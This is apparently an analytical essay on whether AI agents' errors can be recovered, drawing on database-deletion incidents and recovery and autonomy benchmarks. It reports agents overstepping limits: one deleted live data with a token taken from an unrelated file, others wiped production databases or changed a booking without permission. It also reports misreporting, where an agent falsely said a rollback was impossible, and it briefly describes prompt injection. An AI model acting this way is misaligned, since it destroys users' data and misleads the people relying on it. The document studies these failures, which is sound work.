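According to Lemkin's posts, quoted by LatestLY, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature didn't work on databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that included database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

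Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, credits Replit. Both could be right if Lemkin started a rollback that Replit's software carried out. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company was separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

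Because Lemkin started the rollback, the error was recoverable under set 4, which includes rescue by people. It was also recoverable under set 2 if the agent could have started the rollback, but the published accounts don't show whether it could. The agent's wrong answer didn't affect whether the data could be restored, but it could easily have led a user to give up on data that a documented feature could bring back.

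### A copy that the customer couldn't see

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into mismatched login credentials while working on a test version of the system. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent had guessed that this would affect only the test version, but the volume held the live database.

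The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups stored with the volume seemed to be gone too. PocketOS went back online with the newest backup Crane could recover, which was three months old. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their reservations. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

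In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the hosting provider recovered the database and that its customer, PocketOS, has all its data back. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every user, even those who haven't set up backups, in case of events such as hardware failure. Neither the agent nor PocketOS could have restored the data without Railway.

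The recovery time is less clear. Upsun, a competing hosting company, writes that Railway's chief executive stepped in on Sunday evening, after about thirty hours. But Friday afternoon to Sunday evening is about two days, so the thirty-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, which appeared before the recovery.

The agent's token gave it permission to access the whole account. Railway's API, the interface that other programs use, carried out the deletion at once and had no command to reverse it. Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it described deleting a database volume as the most irreversible action possible. That was a fair description if only the agent's own ability to undo the deletion counts, but it was wrong if help from Railway's staff counts too.

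Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and the API now offers an instant undo. An agent with a suitable token may therefore be able to undo the same mistake itself, which would move the error from set 4 to set 2.

### A live database used as a disposable one

The July 2026 case is based on one developer's account on Reddit. The developer had given Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, direct access to the live database of a personal website. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent was repairing the database's structure when it ran the command `prisma migrate diff`.

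Prisma is a tool for managing databases, and this command compares two versions of a database's structure. To work out what the structure should be, Prisma replays the history of changes in a second, disposable "shadow" database. It usually creates that database automatically, but Prisma says many hosting companies don't allow this, so the user has to supply one. The agent supplied the site's live database. Prisma wiped it, as it would any shadow database, and began to rebuild it from an out-of-date history.

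The agent's error affected all 22 tables in the database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports the loss of nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely because the old history didn't contain them. The agent stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

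Some of the data survived in backups and some elsewhere, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. It isn't clear how much of this work the agent did. With access to the code and the database, it could probably have recreated the tables and reloaded any content it could find, but it couldn't have recovered a review that no longer existed anywhere. A partial recovery was therefore possible under set 4, and perhaps under a smaller set, but nobody has reported a complete one.

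### A television season with no working backup

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. Örn (2026) wrote in a summary from the same day, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, that the deletion wiped out many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

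TV4 later said its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at the production company, "not AI" (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* also mentions this finding, although its headline blames an agent. Mastiff's account is public only through TV4, whose press officer said the company had reported a technical failure. The sources who blamed an agent are unnamed, and TV4 is an interested party, so this may not have been an agent's error. The recovery is still worth examining because it would have been the same whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

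TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, said that the backup hadn't worked. The raw footage survived, but editors have to recut the whole season. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) quotes her as saying that this is "no problem" apart from the lost time. The premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027, a delay of at least 40 days.

Whether the deletion was recoverable depends on what counts as success. If TV4 wants a finished season, set 4 is enough, because the editors can make one. If it wants the original edit, the deletion is unrecoverable under every set, because no copy exists. The deletion is also unrecoverable if the season has to premiere on November 22, and a broadcaster's goal usually includes a date.

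### The four cases side by side

| | Replit | PocketOS | Opus 5 | Television season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the deletion destroyed | Database of business contacts | Live rental database, apparently with its backups | Contents of 22 tables on a personal site | Finished edit of a season |
| What the agent could do | Possibly start the rollback, which it called impossible | Nothing, since the API had no undo | Rebuild tables and reload any data it could find | Unknown, and TV4 denies that an agent was involved |
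| Who restored what | Lemkin restored the database with Replit's rollback | Railway restored the full database | The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the site from backups and other sources | Editors must recut the season from raw footage |
| Time taken | Five days at most | Probably about two days | Not reported | Delay of at least 40 days |
| What stayed lost | Any work since the checkpoint | No data, according to Railway | Some content | The original edit |
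| Whose account exists | Lemkin's and Replit's | Crane's and Railway's | The developer's only | TV4's and unnamed sources' |
| Smallest sufficient helper set | 4, or 2 if the agent could start the rollback | 4, including the provider's staff | 4 or smaller for part of the data, none known for all of it | 4 for a new edit, none for the original |

### Was the PocketOS data recoverable all along?

Railway's restore seems to prove that the deletion was recoverable. P*(s) depends on what the helpers can do, whether or not anybody knows they can do it. If Railway had a usable copy on Friday and its staff could restore it, P* under set 4 was above 0 from the moment of the deletion. Crane's belief on Saturday that the data might be gone was a mistake about the state of the world, like the Replit agent's.

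But PocketOS could not have counted on this beforehand. Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command. In the forum thread *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway had any internal copy. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread mentions no restore, and the forum's software later marked it as solved for inactivity.

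If Railway kept disaster backups for every user at that point, it may have had a copy of this customer's data too. If so, the difference may have been that someone at Railway looked for Crane's copy. Crane had named the company's chief executive in public posts within ten minutes of the deletion, and the story spread widely.

These two views answer different questions, and some invented numbers show how far apart they can be. Suppose that, before the deletion, a careful engineer would have given a 10% chance that Railway had a hidden copy and would agree to use it. If such a restore works 95% of the time, the forecast chance of recovery is

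0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

After Railway has found the copy and agreed to help, the same calculation gives a 0.95 probability of recovery. If a temporary outage counts as 10 units of harm and a permanent loss as 1,000, the expected harm from the deletion is about 906 units by the first estimate and about 60 by the second. Someone deciding on Thursday whether to leave that token where an agent could find it should have used 906, even though the data came back.

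The restore proves that recovery was possible with the provider's help, but one success doesn't show that it was likely. It makes sense to count the help that arrived when judging what happened, but only help that people had good reason to expect should count when deciding what an agent may do. The Replit rollback qualifies because the company had documented it before the deletion. Railway's disaster backups don't qualify for PocketOS, even though Railway kept them on purpose.

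After Railway described those backups in public, another customer asked about them when a command had deleted all the tables in a live database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, docrocket-mad cited the company's post about PocketOS and requested the same check. The pinned answer was that the two cases were very different. In the PocketOS case, the agent had deleted a volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure. Here the volume was intact, and the database had correctly carried out a command that Railway couldn't reverse unless the customer had set up backups.

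The two accidents look nearly the same to the customer, since in both a business loses its bookings and customer records. After the second, the customer ended up trying to reconstruct the data from a saved copy of the database's files and its log of recent changes. A helper list naming only "Railway's staff" would have been right for the first accident and wrong for the second, so the list needs to specify which errors the staff can repair.

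The opposite mistake is to count on a backup that doesn't work. In the television case, anyone would have put Mastiff's backup on the list in advance, but it failed. An operator can discover such a problem beforehand by restoring a backup as a test.

### What a successful restore still costs

Even when a restore works, the owner usually loses something. The restored system has nothing from between the snapshot and the deletion, so people have to redo that work or do without it. They also lose the time between the deletion and the restore, when the system may be down.

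Railway's *Backups* documentation page, from before the PocketOS deletion, lists daily, weekly and monthly schedules. If a deletion is equally likely at any moment, the newest backup is on average half an interval old, so about 12 hours of work is lost with daily backups, three and a half days with weekly ones, and 15 days with monthly ones. The newest backup PocketOS had was three months old until Railway found a newer copy.

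Work done after a deletion can make the restore harder. PocketOS and its customers spent the weekend entering bookings into a system based on the old backup. When the full database came back, somebody presumably had to combine it with those entries. The old backup also lacked accounts for newer customers, whom the payment company Stripe was still billing. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks, and the full restore probably shortened it.

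Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the conversation with the agent. A user who keeps working before rolling back loses that work too. The agent may also have no record of its mistake, and in the AgentRewind tests, a complete rollback without notes did worse than no rollback.

Restoring the wrong snapshot can also make recovery harder. According to Railway's instructions, restoring a backup removes all the newer ones, so someone who goes back too far can't then try a later backup. Railway keeps the previous volume, which gives some protection unless that volume is the damaged one. The company also offers point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to any moment in an archived period and can bring t₀ very close to t₁, but it has to be switched on before the accident.

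P* leaves out all of these costs, but an owner choosing between two hosting companies would care a great deal about them.

### Why these cases give no rate

It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that agents' deletions usually need human rescue. People rarely post about a table that the agent restored within a minute, and a company that lost data for good may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose that agents repair 900 of every 1,000 deletions themselves and the other 100 need outside help. If one of the 900 and five of the 100 become public, five of the six known cases needed outside help, although the true share is 10%. (These numbers are invented too.)

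Many public cases start with one person's post. Gil mentions a Brazilian developer who wrote on X in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted an entire live database, and the investor Matt Shumer, who reported losing almost all the files on a Mac. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes having to recover a wiped database by hand. That user had only a few clients, and the report might never have been noticed outside the forum. None of these posts includes a count of how often the same tools ran without deleting anything.

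Incident databases don't solve this problem, because their entries can be out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary was written by an AI, lists "significant data loss" among the results, although Railway reported recovering everything. A count of unrecoverable errors based on such entries could include one that the provider had fixed.

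Publicity may also change the outcome. Crane's post reached a large audience before Railway restored the data, while the customer who had asked quietly eleven days earlier was refused. If companies try harder when many people are watching, well-known cases will end in recovery more often than others, and set 4 will look more dependable than it is for little-known customers.

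## Benchmarks that separate self-recovery from human rescue

Benchmarks also record the runs in which an agent fixed its own mistake and carried on, unlike the public reports of deletions. Three benchmarks from 2026 test recovery in different ways. ReInBench counts only repairs that agents make themselves, HAS-Bench adds a person to tasks that agents failed alone, and BackBench starts its agents after the damage has happened.

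### Errors that agents fixed themselves

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench from 1,259 traces, which are step-by-step records of agent runs. In 986 of them, the agent did desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as editing a spreadsheet, and in the other 273 it worked on websites.

Two language models separately marked the errors in each trace. For each error, they recorded where it began, where the agent showed that it had noticed, where the agent recovered, and what the trace had to contain for the recovery to count. Three researchers checked every annotation by hand. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole trace and settled the labels together. They could see the models' labels while checking, which may have influenced them.

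In one trace, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the mistake one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site and resumed the search. Agents also recover without any sign of having noticed a mistake. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages, learning nothing new, and then pick the right product.

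The traces contain 1,403 errors. Agents recovered from 725 of them, including 172 they showed no sign of noticing. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, and the slowest took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web.

It would be hasty to conclude that websites are harder to recover on. A different model did the web tasks, and those traces had no screenshots, so annotators may have missed some recoveries. The counts for each model also show why a recovery rate can mislead:

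| Model and tasks | Traces | Errors | Self-recovered | Unrecovered errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

GPT-5 has the lowest recovery rate, but it left fewer than half as many unrecovered errors per trace as Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it made fewer errors. Their tasks differed, so this doesn't show which agent is better. On the same desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 but left slightly more errors unrecovered.

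### Why an unrecovered error may not be a dead end

ReInBench labels an error "not recovered" if the agent hadn't resolved it by the end of the trace. This describes what one agent did before it stopped. If P_π(s) is the probability that an agent following policy π reaches the goal from state s, then by the definition of P*

P_π(s) ≤ P*(s)

and a low value on the left leaves the value on the right open. If the agent looking for a flight had never noticed its mistake, the error would have counted as unrecovered, although a single click in the right field would have fixed it.

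The completion rates give direct evidence of this. In 727 traces with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from some. If an agent reaches the goal, P* was above 0 in every state it passed through. So if the benchmark scored the tasks correctly, none of the errors was a dead end in about a fifth of the traces with no recoveries.

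Agents succeeded slightly less often when they recovered from only some of their errors than when they recovered from none. This may be because partial recovery requires at least two errors, while many of the traces with no recovery probably had only one. The gap between 60.0% and 20.6% also doesn't show how much recovery itself helped, because an easy task makes both recovery and completion more likely.

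The measured recovery rate also depends on how long the trace continues after the error. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of fixing a certain error at each step. If the trace ends five steps after the error, the probability that the agent has recovered is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If it ends after 20 steps, the probability is 88% for the same agent and the same error.

An error may also be fatal for one model and minor for another. Duan and colleagues looked at desktop tasks on which all three models made errors and at least one recovered from all its errors. Only one model did so on 52.9% of these tasks, and all three did on 7.8%. However, the models made different errors, so some may have had easier ones to fix.

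*Recovery-Bench* comes closer to a direct test by starting agents from the environments and action histories of runs that had already failed. GPT-5 did comparatively poorly on command-line tasks from a clean start but improved significantly in this test. One model can therefore succeed from a state where another failed, even with the same tools.

### The same tasks with a person available

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research planning and bargaining. Each agent first worked with no way to contact anyone. It then started the same task again with a person as an equal partner, whom it could ask for missing information, comments on its work, or permission to take an action. The person could also carry out actions that the agent couldn't.

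Their *rescue rate* is the share of tasks failed alone that the agent completes with a person:

rescue rate = (failed alone and completed with a person) / (failed alone)

The highest rate was 65.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 30 research tasks. It completed four of these alone and 17 of the 26 it had failed with a person's help. Its average across the six domains was 28.1%, compared with 17.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that usually couldn't use the help.

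The formula leaves out tasks that the agent completed alone but failed with a person. The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many there were for GPT-4.1:

| Domain | Tasks | Completed alone | Gained with a person | Lost with a person | Completed with a person | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7.7% |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 28.0% |
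| Coding | 115 | 45 | 24 | 9 | 60 | 34.3% |
| Research | 30 | 4 | 17 | 1 | 20 | 65.4% |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 40 | 25.8% |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.1% |

On airline tasks the rescue rate was positive, but the agent did worse with a person than without one. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse on telecom tasks, where its success rate fell from 11% to 6%.

Some of the gains and losses may be due to chance, because each model had one run per task in each condition. If an agent had a 30% chance of completing each task and the person contributed nothing, its rescue rate would still be about 30%, because it would complete about that share of the failed tasks on a second try. Wu and colleagues reduced this effect by setting the models to choose their most probable output. A second run without a person would show how much of the effect remains.

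In these runs, GPT-4.1 simulated the person and judged any outcome that a program couldn't check. For the 65.4% figure, it was also the agent. To see whether this inflated the results, Wu and colleagues tried four models in the person's role on 60 of the tasks. GPT-4.1 as the agent completed 15.0% of these alone, 26.7% when GPT-4.1 also played the person, and up to 40.0% when another model did. The simulated person improved the success rate with all four models, but the size of the gain depended on the model. Changing the simulated person's manner also changed the success rate, by as much as 63 percentage points in bargaining.

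### Help that comes before the error

HAS-Bench counts a task as rescued even when the person prevents an error instead of repairing it. The agent first works alone, then starts the task again from the beginning with a person available. In one rescued airline task, a customer wanted the cheapest flights on the following day. Working alone, the agent kept the original business-class cabin without asking and changed the booking without permission. With a person available, it learned that the customer wanted economy and booked it correctly.

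Wu and colleagues' reviewers also rejected any task that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically without a person. In many of the remaining tasks, the person has a fact or preference that the agent can't look up, so an agent working alone can reach the goal only by guessing, even if it has made no errors. The rescue rate on these tasks partly measures how much information the designers withheld from the agent, so it shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

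One of their experiments allowed GPT-4.1 only one kind of help at a time. Feedback is the closest to repair after an error, because it concerns work the agent has already produced. With feedback alone, the agent completed between 17% and 44% of the tasks it had failed, depending on the type of difficulty. With clarification alone, the range was 14% to 48%. Clarification worked better than feedback when the person had unstated requirements (29% against 17%), while feedback worked better when the output needed repeated checking (31% against 14%).

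Asking for permission had a different effect, which was to prevent unapproved actions. In 35 tasks that involved protected actions, the agent never took one without approval when it could only ask for permission, but it did in about half the tasks when it could only ask for information or feedback. This protection is valuable, but it comes before the action, so it counts as approval rather than rescue.

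More human involvement often didn't help. Offering all three kinds of help did worse than the best single kind for five of the six types of difficulty, though some of the gaps were small. In another test, on coding and research tasks, the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point instead of waiting for questions. GPT-4.1 then completed 27 tasks it had failed when the person waited, but failed 13 it had previously completed. A language model reviewed those 13 and classified seven of the interventions as premature and six as redundant or distracting.

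An agent can also ignore the person. With a partner who mostly waited for questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had a rescue rate of 0 on the research tasks. It handed in proposals for 26 of the 30 tasks, but none was good enough to pass. The person contributed only 10.9% of the steps, the lowest share for any model in any domain. Because the agent seldom involved its partner, the result doesn't show whether a person could have rescued those tasks.

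### Starting from the damage

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BackBench, a set of 50 Linux desktop tasks that each begin after an agent has made an error, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code. Each starting state appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with 50. The agent is told what went wrong, so the benchmark tests whether it can repair the error, but not whether it would notice it.

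In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information to a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. To recover well, the agent has to delete the message, check who can still open the file, post it in the right channel and tell the people affected.

BackBench has human judges watch videos of two attempts and choose the better one, so it doesn't measure the share of errors recovered. This made sense for comparing methods, but an attempt can win the comparison and still leave most of the damage in place. Li and colleagues also built an automated judge, and its instructions explicitly allow this. An agent that finds it can't reverse the harm can still earn a high score if it responds sensibly by documenting the loss, informing the user, preventing a repeat and securing what remains.

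To find out what people value in a recovery, Li and colleagues asked 230 people with programming skills to compare written recovery plans. The participants rated each plan on eight qualities from 1 to 5 and then chose the one they would want the agent to carry out. Over 1,130 comparisons, the qualities related to their choices as follows, with the other ratings held constant:

| Quality | Effect of one extra point on the odds of being chosen |
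|---|---|
| Speed | 29% higher |
| Focus on the core problem | 28% higher |
| Comprehensiveness | 27% lower |
| Likelihood of success, prevention of repeats, avoiding new harm, communication, respect for user choice | No clear effect |

So people preferred quick, narrow repairs. A plan that covers more may also seem more complicated, and the ratings for focus and speed may not fully capture this, so the result for comprehensiveness doesn't mean that people wanted damage left behind. It is more surprising that the likelihood of success made no clear difference. Participants were reading about imaginary accidents and wouldn't suffer the consequences if a plan failed, so an owner whose customer table is missing might choose differently.

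Preferences also varied by situation, with respect for user choice mattering more in mental health support, for instance, and speed mattering more in traffic routing. On 130 pairs that two people rated independently, agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, though careless or confused answers would produce much the same result.

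These preferences were still consistent enough to be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans for each BackBench task, and a small model trained on the comparisons picked one. Judges preferred the resulting attempts to Claude Sonnet 4.5's unaided attempts about 67% of the time. The planning instructions ruled out emailing the user or anyone else, so this evaluation mostly covers repairs an agent can make on the computer it is using.

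### One error, four continuations

None of these benchmarks keeps the error the same and varies only the help the agent gets. ReInBench includes the error but no helpers, HAS-Bench includes a helper but restarts from the beginning, and BackBench compares repairs but doesn't vary who may make them. The AgentRewind experiment came closest. It continued copies of 50 failed runs with and without rollback tools, but it didn't include a person.

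A fuller experiment could work like this:

1. Run agents on ordinary tasks in virtual machines, saving snapshots from the start.
2. When an agent makes an error, freeze the run and save everything, including the agent's context, the files, running programs and any simulated outside services.
3. Make four copies. Let the agent continue with its ordinary actions only, with an undo tool it can call, with software that also restores snapshots automatically, and with a person who may also step in.
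4. Repeat each continuation several times, with the same limit on steps, and record whether the task gets done.

In an invented example, 100 frozen errors lead to 52 completed tasks with ordinary actions, 64 when undo is added, 66 when automatic restores are added too, and 88 when a person can also help. The agent's success rate would be 52% or 64%, depending on whether undo counts, and a person would add 22 percentage points to the 66% achieved with software alone. If no added helper caused a previously completed task to fail, HAS-Bench's formula would give a rescue rate of 75%, or 36 of the 48 tasks that ordinary actions didn't complete. Unlike P*, the measured success rates could also fall as helpers are added.

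The result would depend on when the person steps in. Half the recoveries on ReInBench's desktop tasks took no more than two steps, so someone who intervened immediately would often fix errors that the agent was about to fix itself. Duan and colleagues trained software to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged about 64% of the errors the agent didn't recover from, and about 28% of its warnings were false alarms. They haven't tested whether acting on the warnings leads to more completed tasks. The simplest approach would be to test two versions, one with immediate help and one with help after, say, five steps.

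Waiting might also help agents recover from later errors. After recovering from one error, agents in ReInBench recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of other types. Duan and colleagues think that the agents reuse what worked before. But an agent that has recovered from an error once has shown that it can handle that type, so its recovery rate for similar errors would be higher even if it learned nothing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using frozen runs to compare how agents handle a second error after fixing the first themselves and after a person fixed it for them.

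One success in the experiment would prove that an error isn't a dead end, so several models should try each frozen state, along with a human expert limited to the agent's tools and permissions. Failures prove much less, because an agent that fails in ten independent continuations could still have up to a 26% chance of success (at 95% confidence), and a better agent's chance could be higher. To establish that P*(s) = 0, somebody has to examine the state and show, for example, that no copy of the table exists anywhere.

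An agent that expects an easy reset may take a risk it would otherwise avoid, as in the three-state planning example. Freezing runs would also not measure this effect, because the agent makes its error before it knows what help it will get. To measure it, researchers would have to count errors in separate runs where agents know from the start who will help them.

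## What measures of autonomy count as help

Autonomy scores, like recovery rates, depend on whether a machine still gets credit for a job when a person steps in. Engineers who work on self-driving cars have a written rule for this, but developers of language-model agents don't, and they account for help in several ways.

### Who takes over when a car fails

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on, including watching the road and reacting to traffic. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must perform the *fallback*, the standard's term for the response required if something fails or the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for.

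At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after signaling for a takeover, and the person then either drives on or brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 4, the system must be able to make that stop by itself. A passenger may take over if the car allows it, but the car's safety can't depend on that.

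A car that can stop safely on its own only some of the time doesn't qualify as Level 4. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, describes a car that can pull onto the shoulder after a failure. If the failure happens on a bridge with no shoulder, the car may need its driver, so it is still Level 3.

A stop by software outside the driving system doesn't count toward Level 4 either. If the person in a Level 3 car ignores the request to take over, a separate function may stop the car in its lane. J3016 treats this as a function of the vehicle, not of the driving system. Such a stop resembles a restore by surrounding software (set 3).

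The rule for remote help depends on what the remote person does. Wendling's example is a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If somebody in an operations center steers it past with a joystick, that is *remote driving*, and the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle does the maneuver itself, that is *remote assistance*, and the vehicle is Level 4. J3016 adds other cases:

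| Help from a distance | Who drives | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers past a double-parked car | Person | 3 |
| A person sends instructions for passing it | System | 4 |
| A person sees on camera that an object in the road is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to go on | System | 4 |
| A delivery vehicle parks itself after a failure, and a person then drives it back to the yard remotely | System until it has parked, then the person | 4 |

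The last case is consistent with the first, although a person drives remotely in both, because the delivery vehicle had already reached safety on its own. A Level 4 vehicle has to be able to do that, and has to do its own driving in traffic, but it doesn't have to finish every trip alone. The parked vehicle has succeeded if the goal is only to stop safely, but it may be in a dead end without human help if the goal is to deliver the parcels.

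AVSC (2023), a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, also describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a United Nations proposal, likewise covers support for a system that continues to do all the driving, though it calls this a developing area. This distinction may still change, because ISO has listed its version of J3016 for revision.

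J3016 assigns levels by the role that designers intend for the person and the system, regardless of what happens on the road, so a driver who stops paying attention still counts as the driver. A car that needs remote advice every mile could therefore have the same level as one that needs it once a year, and a fleet owner can't tell from the level alone how many remote assistants to hire.

The rule only partly carries over to software agents. Stopping usually makes a car safer, but it doesn't restore a deleted table. The agent that wiped a personal website's database in July 2026 stopped, checked the damage and reported it, but the data was still gone. For an agent, a safe stop would have to leave the data intact or in a state the agent can restore.

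### The least help an agent needs

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without user involvement. It names five levels, each after the user's role. An *operator* directs the work, and a *collaborator* shares it with the agent. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences. An *approver* gets involved only when the agent can't resolve an obstacle, and an *observer* can only watch or use an emergency off-switch.

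To find an agent's level, they propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user stands by to help:

1. Choose a success rate T that the agent has to reach.
2. Run the agent on the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it belongs at the observer level.
3. Otherwise, run it again with the kind of help an approver gives, then with a consultant's advice, and so on until it reaches T.
4. Assign the level from a record of the help it had when it first succeeded.

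Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks alone, 78% with an approver and 90% with a consultant (invented numbers). It belongs at the observer level if the threshold T is 65%, the approver level if T is 75%, and the consultant level if T is 85%. A level therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports T. As in HAS-Bench, each round is a new attempt, so an agent may reach T partly by luck.

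At Feng and colleagues' approver level, the approver gives two kinds of help. They sign off on consequential actions and provide passwords, and they also step in when the agent reaches a failure state that stops the work. In the customer-record migration, the approver might permit the agent to delete the old table when the move is finished, or might restore a table it deleted by mistake. An agent that never makes a mistake but needs approval could therefore end up at the same level as one that regularly breaks things.

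The definition and the test can also give different results. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Such an agent might fail the first round of the test because it stalls while waiting for an answer. A less capable agent that works freely might fail the same round because it gets the tasks wrong. Only the record of later rounds would distinguish the two.

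They define the user as whoever made the initial request, so the user can be another AI agent. If a supervising agent asked for the migration and then restored a dropped table, its help would count as user involvement. The same repair by a monitoring script wouldn't count, even though no human took part in either case.

### Counting approvals with TCR@k

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, count individual interventions instead. They want to protect agents from prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Security software tracks which data is untrusted and checks every tool call against a policy. A person must approve any call that fails the check.

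Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of calls in that run that fail the check. For n tasks, the *task completion rate under at most k interventions* is

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no approvals. With no limit on k, TCR@k is the ordinary completion rate. The *HITL load* (for "human in the loop") sums v(τᵢ) over the completed tasks.

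No person approves anything during these tests. Kolluri and colleagues let each run continue, count the calls that would have needed approval, and assume a person would have approved them. They think this assumption is reasonable only for completed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent kept trying actions that failed the check, and a person would probably have given up on it. The HITL load therefore excludes failed tasks.

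The count also depends on what one intervention covers. For example, an agent might have to carry out ten items from a to-do list in an untrusted email. A person could approve each action, or endorse the email once and let the agent do all ten without asking. The agent does the same work either way, but v is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### What changes if k counts rescues

In the formal model, an approval can look much like a rescue. If the only route to the goal includes an action that needs a signature, P*(s) is 0 when no person can act and may be well above 0 when one can. But a rescue repairs damage the agent has already done, whereas an approval lets the agent past an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose, and the agent may have done nothing wrong.

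Approvals are also easier to score than rescues. An approval lets the agent do what it was about to do anyway, so one run per task gives TCR@k for every k. A rescue changes the state, which affects the rest of the run. Experimenters therefore have to provide a real or simulated helper, and the score partly measures how good that helper is. They also can't assume that every rescue works, whereas Kolluri and colleagues can reasonably assume that a user would approve a step in a task that ended well.

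Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A completes 70 alone and 20 more with one rescue each. Agent B completes 60 alone and 35 more with one rescue each. (These numbers are invented, like those in the calculations that follow.)

| Rescues allowed per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 90 | 95 |

A does better than B when working alone but worse when somebody can help. The rescue-rate formula from HAS-Bench would hide that lead, because it gives A 67% and B 88%.

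The choice between them depends on how reliable the help is. If a rescuer turns up with probability q each time, A completes 70 + 20q tasks on average and B completes 60 + 35q. These are equal when

70 + 20q = 60 + 35q, so q = 2/3

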